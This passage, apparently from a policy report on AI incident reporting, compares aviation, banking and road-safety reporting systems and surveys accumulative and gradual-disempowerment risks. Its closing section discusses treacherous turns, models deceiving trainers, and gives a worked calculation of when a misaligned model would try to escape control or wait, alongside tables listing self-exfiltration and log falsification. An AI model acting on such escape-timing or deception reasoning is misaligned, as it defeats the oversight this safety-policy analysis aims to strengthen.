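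A mandatory system needs clear definitions, because companies exploit vague ones. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, so their work is more useful for choosing between designs than for deciding whether AI reporting is worthwhile.

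*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, is more cautious about scope. It supports adverse-event reporting, a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report side effects that nobody predicted. The main attraction of this approach is that regulators can learn about new dangers without listing every one in advance. Developers also have little to do in quiet periods, because they file only when something happens.

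They expect it to be hard to define the events, pay for staff to investigate them, and get companies to comply. On staffing, they cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory cyber incident reports, though they think the benefits are probably much larger.

Bommasani and colleagues advise agencies to begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it later, since some earlier systems had such inclusive criteria that useful reports risked getting lost among the rest. But an agency that receives only reports of grave harm can't tell from them what it is missing. To partly address this, Bommasani and colleagues tell agencies to look actively for gaps and propose that users report voluntarily alongside the developers' mandatory reports. If users noticed a danger that developers had no duty to report, the agency would have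 a reason to widen the criteria.

### Events that need no estimate of harm

A weakness of near-miss rules is that someone must judge what might have happened. Public health has a partial solution in the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks. A country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype, within 24 hours of assessing it. It doesn't matter how ill the patient is or whether anyone else has caught the disease.

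This is an *unconditional trigger*, an event that someone must report regardless of how much harm it did. Such a trigger makes sense when one case reveals a lot. Smallpox no longer circulates, so a single case means the virus has escaped from a laboratory or somebody has released it. Wild polio paralyses roughly one in 200 of the people it infects, so one paralysed child suggests that about 200 others have caught it.

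A good trigger for AI would also have to be rare and easy to recognise. The events in this table are plausible candidates.

| Event | What one case reveals | Existing duty to report it if nobody is injured |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a model's weights without permission | The developer's security failed, and nobody can recall the copy | Signatories of the EU Code of Practice, if the breach is serious |
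| A model copies its own weights to computers outside the developer's control | The developer may no longer be able to switch it off | The same |
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's computers | The developer's barriers do not hold against this model | In California and New York, only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
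| A model falsifies the logs that record its actions | The developer can't trust its other records of that model | In California and New York, on the same condition |

Some of the events in the table already have support. Arnold and Llerena, Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would all include model theft even without harm. The table leaves out "loss of control" because the term describes a conclusion, and two engineers could look at the same logs and disagree about it. They are less likely to disagree about whether an agent logged in to another company's server.

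The cancelled overdose would not trigger a report under this list, and it probably shouldn't. Agents often make numerical errors, and an unconditional rule about them would produce too many reports. Under the health regulations, officials assess less clear-cut outbreaks by asking whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these four questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO.

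An AI version of the test might include four questions: whether the event could have killed or seriously injured someone, whether it surprised the developer, whether the same model does the same job elsewhere, and whether a safeguard failed. For the cancelled overdose, the answer to at least two is yes, because the dose could have killed people and other cities run the same agent. For a sensor reading that is off by one per cent, the answer to only one is yes. The questions reintroduce some judgement about potential severity, but most errors plainly fail the test, so a lawyer has less reason to file everything.

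The comparison with disease has limits. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but engineers would have to decide what counts as leaving a test environment when the test allows some internet access. Doctors also chose which diseases to report after long experience with them. Nobody has long experience with frontier models, so the first list of reportable AI incidents would probably leave out something important.

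### Aviation's ten thousand reports a month

NASA's experience suggests that near-miss reporting does not always overwhelm the people who read the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme five months after the TWA crash. The FAA realised that its power to punish would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA to run the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

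The FAA also offers limited immunity, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate for an inadvertent violation if the pilot sends NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

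ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. Annual reports rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, fell to 65,656 in 2020 when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. In 2025, ASRS averaged 11,000 reports a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. By April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million reports in total.

Two analysts look at each report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell a routine mistake from a new danger. They group reports of the same event, pick out those that deserve closer study, and may phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the slip with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

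When a report points to a hazard, analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, they told the FAA that two charts seemed to give different directions for aircraft to circle at one navigation beacon. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to have the charts corrected by October. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports.

In the invented comparison of two thresholds, the low threshold brought in 10,000 reports a year, and one in a thousand was a true precursor. ASRS gets that many reports in a typical month, and about 3.5 in a thousand lead to an alert. The system has run for fifty years with only a small share of urgent reports, though an alert about a misprinted chart is not the same as a precursor of a disaster. It helps that researchers search the other reports for patterns and that NASA prints some of them in a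 monthly newsletter for pilots.

However, the number of reports alone is a weak measure of safety. AIN reported that filings had fallen at another voluntary programme, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, or that fewer employees were bothering to report. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

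AI reports could also be harder to manage than pilots' reports because software can file them automatically. A pilot has to write each report, so most events that the pilot considers trivial never reach NASA. A developer's monitoring software could flag ten thousand unusual actions in a few hours and file a report on each. An AI reporting system modelled on ASRS would need a person to decide that an event is worth reporting, or at least a rule that requires developers to group similar events.

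### Banking's searchable archive

American banks must report signs of money laundering or other crimes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They filed 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They filed 4.8 million the following year, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure.

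Banks have good reason to file defensively, because a missing report can bring a fine. OlarteMoure puts the civil penalties in FinCEN's 2025 review at more than $1.3 billion. But the number of reports doesn't show how many are defensive, because banks are unlikely to label them that way. Banks may file many reports simply because many transactions are suspicious.

Nobody could read 12,870 reports a day as carefully as NASA's analysts read theirs, so investigators search the reports when they already have a suspect. Bramwell (2026), in *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, reports that the tax authority's criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against bank filings in the 2025 fiscal year and ran more than 3.9 million searches. These figures show how often investigators searched, not how often they found anything. An FBI figure is a better sign of usefulness.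 About 15.4% of the bureau's active investigations in the 2023 fiscal year were directly linked to suspicious-activity reports or to the separate reports that banks file on large cash transactions (RegReport, 2024).

According to the IRS, teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to search suspicious-activity reports for new leads and assign the promising ones to the right agency. The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years. If the reports were spread evenly, each team would get about 50,000 a year, so it can follow up only a small share.

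Banking therefore shows that a huge volume of reports can be useful as an archive, even if it gives poor warning. A report that detectives find two years late can still help convict someone. Similarly, if the water agent poisoned a town, investigators could search an archive of AI reports and find the overdose that the engineer cancelled the month before. That would help them trace the fault and warn other cities, but the report could have protected the town only if someone had read it when it arrived.

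Even an archive is useful only if its reports can be matched with one another. Bank reports contain names and account numbers. AI reports would need similar identifiers, such as the exact model version and the company running it. This is a practical reason for Kara's recommendation on tracing agents.

### What a higher threshold hid on the roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) offers the closest comparison, because it requires companies to report on AI systems that can injure people. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving (as in a robotaxi), and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible.

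FleetOwner reported that the original 2021 order required companies to give notice within 24 hours of any crash involving a death, an injury treated in hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle being towed away, or a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies running automated vehicles also had to file monthly reports of all their other crashes that caused injury or property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed these rules from June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the serious crashes. The monthly reports cover crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and those with less damage only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

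The reports no longer include minor bumps in which another vehicle hits the automated one. They also leave out driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needs towing but nobody goes to hospital, no airbag opens and no pedestrian or cyclist is struck.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that, after reviewing thousands of reports, the agency believed minor bumps were less likely than other crashes to give investigators anything to act on. It wanted to spend its time on more severe events. It also stopped asking companies for duplicate reports and for monthly reports when nothing had happened. Dropping some categories of paperwork saved 5,639 hours a year. The agency now puts the total burden across the industry at 19,208 hours a year, equivalent to fewer than ten people working full time.

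Much of that paperwork was probably useless, but some of the unreported crashes might matter. A software update might make robotaxis brake sharply for shadows, so that drivers behind keep bumping into them at walking pace. If each crash did $600 of damage and hurt nobody, the company would not have to report any of them, even though fifty in one month would suggest that the same fault could cause a pile-up on a motorway. NHTSA accepts that an automated system can contribute to a crash even when its vehicle is standing still. It relies on more severe crashes, consumer complaints and news reports to reveal such problems.

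The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, including cases in which the automated system prevented a collision. It said these reports would increase the burden on companies. They certainly would, but that doesn't show whether the reports would reveal enough to justify the burden.

NHTSA got usable reports partly because its definition of a crash leaves little to argue about. Any physical impact counts if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report once it hears of facts that meet the definition, even if it hasn't verified them, so it can't hold back a report because an internal investigation is still under way.

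NHTSA's approach to setting thresholds is also worth copying. It started with a broad reporting duty and narrowed it after four years, when it had seen which reports led to investigations. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the opposite for AI, starting narrow and broadening later. Starting broad takes more work, but the agency then knows what information it gives up when it raises the threshold. For frontier AI the extra work seems manageable because so few companies would have to report, as long as the triggers are concrete enough to discourage defensive filing.

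### Designing for reluctant reporters

A government that wants to learn of near misses without receiving too many reports can set reporting requirements by urgency. It might require a call within a day for unconditional triggers, a monthly report for other near misses, and only a quarterly count of routine errors. NHTSA's five-day and monthly reports already work roughly this way. This system is weak because it relies on the developer to sort the incidents. If the developer files the cancelled overdose under routine errors, the other cities may go on running the agent for three months.

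Another problem is that the engineers who understand a fault are busy fixing it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would get in the way, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details after resolving the incident. But a notice reading "an agent behaved unexpectedly and we are investigating" gives officials nothing to act on. They would need the power to demand the rest, and Arnold and Llerena would give them powers to investigate.

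Safe harbours address the fear of punishment. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not force disclosure of the reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. But the wider the protection, the harder it is for injured people to prove what a company knew. The FAA's immunity avoids much of this problem because it excludes accidents and covers only fines and suspensions.

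A safe harbour also can't stop customers and investors from reacting badly to a company's report. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries restricted flights from southern Africa. A developer that reports a near miss might likewise lose a hospital contract to a rival that had the same near miss and didn't report it. Pilots have less to fear because NASA can keep them anonymous among thousands of others. A report's source is much harder to hide when only a few companies could have written it.

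Sending reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone, as the FAA did, might reassure developers, but it would not guarantee that they take part. The railway regulator copied ASRS and also asked NASA to run its system, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages companies from sharing information and there are almost no unions to help run the programmes.

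Frontier developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. Little is known about how they use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The companies with the most to report may also be hurt most by reporting, and a legal duty does not fully solve this. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. Wei and Heim describe carmakers who told NHTSA during investigations that a defect did not exist or was unrelated to safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which leaves less to report.

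IAPS suggests making it more expensive for developers to stay silent by having them pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme. They would get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because an authority can't easily tell a company with no near misses from one that hides them.

Reports from other people can help tell them apart. Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for a hybrid system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, and Bommasani and colleagues also favour combining mandatory and voluntary reports. Aviation does this for collisions with birds and other wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of such collisions with commercial aircraft are reported, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main one. A developer has less reason to hide a break-in if it expects the victim to report it anyway. But many near misses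 have no outside victim. If a model tries to copy its own weights and an engineer stops it inside the developer's network, only the company and its employees know, so the authority may depend on an employee being willing to report it.

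## The case for tracking small harms that add up

Even if every employee at the water company reported every near miss, the authority would not hear about the households that the billing software overcharges by two dollars each, because nobody came close to injury. Somebody would have to add up the overcharges to see the total harm.

The simplest reason to track small harms from AI is that their total can be large. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that they could also lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. She calls this the *accumulative hypothesis*.

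She contrasts it with the more familiar *decisive hypothesis*, which holds that the catastrophe would be abrupt. The standard illustration is an AI far more capable than humans whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over factories and power grids to make more of them, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off.

### From small harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment about the year 2040. It begins with harms that people usually discuss as ethical or social problems. AI assistants manipulate what their users believe. Criminals break into household devices, laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop pathogens, and people can no longer reliably check whether a document or voice is genuine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly,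 which erodes trust and infringes rights to privacy and free expression.

At first, each harm mostly affects one part of society. It spreads because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another. One system's mistake can become another's input. If a water company's AI billing agent misreads a meter, a bank's AI credit agent might treat the disputed bill as evidence that the household can't pay its debts. Harms can also reinforce themselves. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further.

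Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city starts with 100 points of resilience and loses five a year to small harms. Every third year it suffers a shock, such as a storm or a bank failure, that it can absorb only if it has at least 40 points. The city absorbs the shocks in years three, six, nine and 12. In year 15 it has 25 points, and a shock no worse than the others causes it to collapse. If the harms compound, so that each year's loss is a tenth larger than the last, the city has only 32 points in year nine and collapses that year.

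An official who rated each shock by the damage it did would have recorded several harmless shocks before the collapse, and the city would have looked sturdy from those records.

In the 2040 scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers society's collapse. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and governments struggle to restore order because, after years of faked news, few people believe what they hear. Countries can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

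This story does not match the theory behind it. Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could cause a catastrophe, but simultaneous attacks on three continents' power grids are not modest and would be catastrophic even in a healthy society. The scenario better supports a weaker claim, that earlier small harms can determine how well people recover from a huge shock.

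Kasirzadeh thinks governments should have two kinds of oversight, one for each hypothesis. For decisive risk, she recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find.

### Why banks looked safe

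In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls this kind of risk "aggregative" and models it on financial crises. No single powerful bank creates a crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't spread or lead to stricter rules. This worked until reserves were so low across the system that the banks could no longer rescue one another.

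Counting bank failures would have given officials little warning, because few banks failed while the danger grew. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the resilience of the whole system. Central banks now do this with stress tests, which estimate whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock.

The comparison with financial crises supports Kasirzadeh's claim that a system can weaken without visible accidents. It is less helpful for working out how to detect such weakening from AI. Bank regulators know that cash reserves matter and can look them up. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how well a country could cope with a blackout after ten years of deepfakes. Economies also recover from financial crises, which makes them a poor model for the irreversible harm in her hypothesis.

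### Losing influence without a crash

In the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" with no final shock. He thought failure would probably not look like a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. A critic's summary of the mechanism, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, is that AI makes it much easier to pursue easily measured goals than hard-to-measure ones, so people keep pursuing the measurable goals long after these have stopped matching what they want.

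Suppose a water company wants safe water but trains an agent to reduce complaints, because complaints are easy to count. At first the agent schedules repairs, and complaints fall because the water improves. Once the easy repairs are done, the agent finds that making the complaint form longer reduces complaints just as well. Complaints keep falling while the water gets worse, and the managers, who look only at complaints, think the agent is succeeding.

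The critic doubted that this scenario was likely enough to worry about, but accepted that none of the objections was decisive. One obvious reason for doubt is that managers can change a bad target once they notice the problem. Christiano answered in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that people may eventually lose the ability to reverse such changes. If AI systems do almost everything and don't want to go back, the humans who do will be too weak to force a reversal.

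Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and shop, but more importantly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for human labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI takes over most of the work, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

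Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. Such states depend less on taxes, so their rulers can listen less to citizens. People could similarly lose influence in the economy, culture and government at once, with losses in one making the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. Competition is enough to cause this, even without a plotting AI or a sudden advance, because a company that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

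In the milder version of this future, people might be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. An authority that counted injuries and complaints might see both fall every year. Even a perfect tally of harms could therefore miss gradual disempowerment, which is not quite a case of small harms adding up. Kulveit and colleagues would instead measure human influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

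| Account | What does the damage | How it ends | What an authority would need to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | One extremely capable system | An abrupt catastrophe | The most advanced models and their developers |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Many systems whose harms interact | A shock that a weakened society can't absorb | Harms in many sectors, and society's ability to recover |
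| Christiano's first scenario | Systems that pursue easily measured goals | People can't steer institutions any more | Gaps between good figures and good results |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that have stopped needing people | A permanent loss of human influence, possibly with no shock at all | How much people still decide and contribute |

Developers are well placed to report on the first row, because the dangerous system is theirs, but they know much less about the other three. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts most of the work of managing gradual loss of control downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met.

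### Petrol prices that nobody agreed on

A smaller, real case shows why a threshold for single incidents can miss this kind of harm. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes *algorithmic collusion* in Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began reacting to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. The paper also mentions similar reports about the largest online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium.

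In a hypothetical town, two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a profit of eight cents a litre, earning €400 each. Their managers check each other's prices once a day. If one station cuts its price by two cents, it can sell 8,000 litres before the other notices, earning €480 that day. This gives each station a reason to undercut the other, which keeps prices low.

Then both stations install software that matches a rival's price cut within minutes. A station that cuts its price no longer attracts extra drivers, so it sells the usual 5,000 litres at six cents' profit per litre and earns €300. Each program learns that cutting prices reduces profit. If one program raises its price by two cents and the other follows, each station earns €500. The programs never exchange a message, and neither owner has asked for a cartel.

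A driver who fills a 50-litre tank now pays one euro more. The stations sell 10,000 litres a day between them, so the town's drivers pay an extra €73,000 a year. If the same thing happened in a thousand towns, drivers would pay an extra €73 million a year.

The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu tested for this effect in German data. They didn't know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only when all the stations had adopted the software. This is good evidence that the interaction matters, but weaker evidence about what the programs had learned, which the economists could not observe directly.

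None of the reporting laws would cover the town's petrol prices. Nobody was hurt or nearly hurt. The software isn't a frontier model, and fuel pricing isn't one of the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act.

Lowering the threshold to the minimum doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a law required a report of every overcharge, even of one cent. The two stations fill about 200 tanks a day, so they would have to send the authority 73,000 reports a year. They would probably file none, because they wouldn't know that they had overcharged anyone. The overcharge is the difference between the price on the sign and the price drivers would have paid if the programs hadn't reacted to each other. Neither the stations nor the software company knows that second price. The company's logs show that the program matched a competitor's price, which is what the customer bought it to do.

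Responsibility is just as hard to assign. Each owner can truthfully say that the software would have done no harm if the other station hadn't installed it too. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes an incident is one system failing on one occasion. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions and from repeated events, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents too.

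Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite an attacker who used Anthropic's Claude for a large cyberattack by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, none of which was clearly a reportable event. This is an easier problem than the petrol prices, which involve no campaign to report, however broadly a legislator defines one. Because one attacker planned all the tasks, a legislator could cover them by defining an incident to include a series of connected acts. California's legislators instead limited catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident.

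Vredenburgh describes a related problem for officials who decide whether to allow a new use of AI. Many of them follow some version of the precautionary principle, which is roughly that they should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Officials who assess each use separately will approve nearly all of them, because each adds very little risk and brings real benefits. But under the same principle, they may have to stop approving new uses if they assess all the uses together. The principle doesn't specify which approach to take. Even an official who suspects that society is near a tipping point can't show that the next approval will push society past it.

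A reporting threshold has the same weakness when officials judge each event separately. Vredenburgh notes that decisive risk can also build up this way, if each slightly more capable model adds a little to the chance of catastrophe.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about small harms sometimes conflate three claims: that the harms matter in themselves, that they add up to something large, and that they could end in irreversible collapse. A person can accept the first two and reject the third.

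Few people dispute that small harms matter in themselves. A household that lost two dollars to a software error should get the money back. This requires a complaints office, which can issue the refund without knowing how many others lost money.

Small harms sometimes add up to a large social harm. The 200,000 households lost $400,000 in total, and the invented petrol stations took €73 million from drivers. But such totals can overstate the loss to society. The station owners gained most of what the drivers lost, so society lost much less than €73 million. Drivers may still have a good complaint, but mainly about who gets the money. It is also harder to add up harms of different kinds, such as overcharges, distress after talking to a chatbot, and the sexualised images that users made with xAI's Grok.

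Systems that react to one another can also cause more harm together than they would separately. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems helped erase nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes, though most of it was recovered the same day. The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can turn a small disturbance into a large one, but not that they permanently weaken a market.

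Irreversible collapse requires much more. The harms must weaken society's ability to recover, people must fail to repair the damage in time, a shock must hit while society is weak, and the survivors must be unable to rebuild. Nobody has seen AI cause this sequence, and we can learn almost nothing about it from expensive petrol.

The distinction affects who should track small harms. If they only add up to large losses, consumer and competition agencies are the natural bodies to track them. An authority that exists to prevent catastrophes would have reason to do so only if small harms could lead to collapse. Anyone who wants that authority to collect petrol prices would have to explain how they relate to collapse.

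### Is the path to collapse too speculative?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies were growing again within two years, and the same connections helped countries share vaccines. To show that a collapse would be permanent, she would need a reason to think people couldn't rebuild, and the pandemic isn't one.

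Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is an advantage, because the world is complex and the model leads researchers to look for interactions. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little help to an official who must decide what to measure next month. She acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to tell when disruptions have become critically significant. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, which may be right but doesn't show that either is likely.

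Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they describe feedback that makes harms worse but leave out feedback that slows them down. People who lose their jobs or their privacy tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb job losses better than other places.

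This matters a great deal in the example of the city. If its residents restored the five points it lost each year, it would stay at 100 and survive every shock. Jedlička overstates the omission, however. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route shows partial recoveries within an overall trend towards greater fragility, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance. But she gives no reason to expect that the resistance will usually fail.

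Kulveit and colleagues give a serious reason to think resistance could become less effective. Throughout history, rulers have needed human soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with AI-run security forces might predict unrest and stop it before it grew. But this applies only after such forces exist, and until then there may be years in which strikes and protests still work. Jedlička expects the approach of very powerful AI to cause serious conflict of its own, and he does not conclude that society is safe.

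Some supporters of early action say that officials can't wait for this dispute to end. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that in interconnected systems, conclusive evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act on it. It gives the example of a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least. The burden of acting early tends to grow steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply. But this argument is strongest for harms that spread within days or weeks. Accumulative harms take years to build up, so officials have time to collect evidence before they do anything drastic, and the argument supports funding that work now.

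### What other institutions already do

The next objection is that an AI authority would duplicate existing work. Competition authorities deal with prices, data protection agencies with privacy, and courts with discrimination. German petrol stations must already report their price changes to the federal competition authority, which let economists study the effect of pricing software without an AI incident law.

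Kasirzadeh replies that separate bodies leave gaps. For example, an agency that looks only at privacy may not notice that lost privacy is making people distrust their banks. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions meant to check one another can also weaken one another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence public policy and public attitudes. Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem. If the state supports everyone whose job AI has taken, those people will depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

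These replies justify having someone compare what different agencies know, but not a new agency that repeats all their work. In the petrol station case, the competition authority already has the prices, so another incident report wouldn't add much. But competition law mainly prohibits agreements, and two programs that merely react to each other may not have made one. The authority lacks a law against the result, or at least a power to investigate it.

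The last objection is that almost anything would soon count as "AI harm". If companies use AI for most of their work, AI will contribute to most of their mistakes, including late parcels and rude emails. Kasirzadeh limits her claim to critically significant social harms and says that not all of them could contribute to an existential catastrophe. But she doesn't say which harms are significant enough, so this only partly answers the objection.

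One way to draw the line is to ask whether a harm makes people less able to cope with the next shock. Repeated false alarms about the water do, because residents learn to ignore them, but expensive petrol mostly doesn't. An authority using this test would have far fewer harms to track, although it would have to leave the overcharged households to a consumer agency.

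## Whether an AI catastrophe would be preceded by a lesser one

The water agent misplaces decimal points whether or not anyone is watching. With thousands of doses to set, it will probably make a small mistake before a terrible one. An AI system that pursued a goal its developer never intended might not start with a small failure. If it could work out that engineers would switch it off if they noticed the goal, it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it.

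Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. They have argued for years about whether such systems would fail visibly before one caused a catastrophe. The answer matters for reporting laws because it affects P(C), the probability that a lesser event crosses the reporting threshold first.

### Why weaker systems might fail first

Much of the argument took place in the comments on a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected warnings by default. Some people deceive others and get caught, so everyone knows that deception happens. Shah thought the same would be true of AI systems unless they went suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated takeover.

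He listed several ways a warning could arise. A system might be too incompetent to have a real goal, yet do something bad enough to show what a more capable version would do. It might have a bad goal and bungle its plan. If a newer system is about to replace it, it might try a plan that will probably fail. Or a researcher, or another AI system, might expose it.

Elsewhere Shah imagined a company that trains a language model to run restaurant tills. Customers discover that it gives them free meals if they tell it a sad story. The company expects the model to adapt once it starts losing money, but two days later it is still giving food away and has lost millions of dollars. Engineers spend months finding the cause. During training, the model could influence the tip but not the price of the meal, so it learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. It gives meals away because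 customers who trick it often feel guilty and leave a large tip.

The model competently pursues the wrong goal. Safety researchers could see that this fault would be much worse in a more powerful system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who doubted that warnings would be enough, said that several months was a long time to spend investigating if AI was advancing quickly.

Developers also replace their models often, which gives a misaligned model less time to wait. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control today and would have an 80% chance in a year. It does better to act now only if

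P(success now) > P(still running in a year) × P(success in a year)

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success if it tries now, and an 80% chance if it waits a year and is still running. If it has a 50% chance of still running in a year, waiting gives it a 40% chance of success, so it does better to wait. If the developer will almost certainly retire it, and it has only a 2% chance of still running, waiting gives it a 1.6% chance of success. It then does better to try now, and 19 times out of 20 it will fail where people can see it.

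A model that expects its successor to have the same goals loses little when the developer replaces it, so it may still do better to wait. Weighing whether to wait also requires the model to estimate its chances of success, but present-day models have very uneven abilities. One that is excellent at breaking into servers may be poor at guessing who monitors them, and so may act too early by mistake.

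### Why a capable system might wait

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI catastrophe could happen without a lesser one first. In a *treacherous turn*, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or shut it down, and then acts on its real goals once it is strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour before that point is weak evidence of safety, because a system that is waiting to act would behave the same way as a safe one.

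In *Without specific countermeasures*, published on Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra explains how ordinary training could produce this behaviour. She imagines a model called Alex that understands how its developers train it and how they think. While people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe. Because people make systematic errors when they judge its work, they sometimes reward it more for deceiving them than for being honest.

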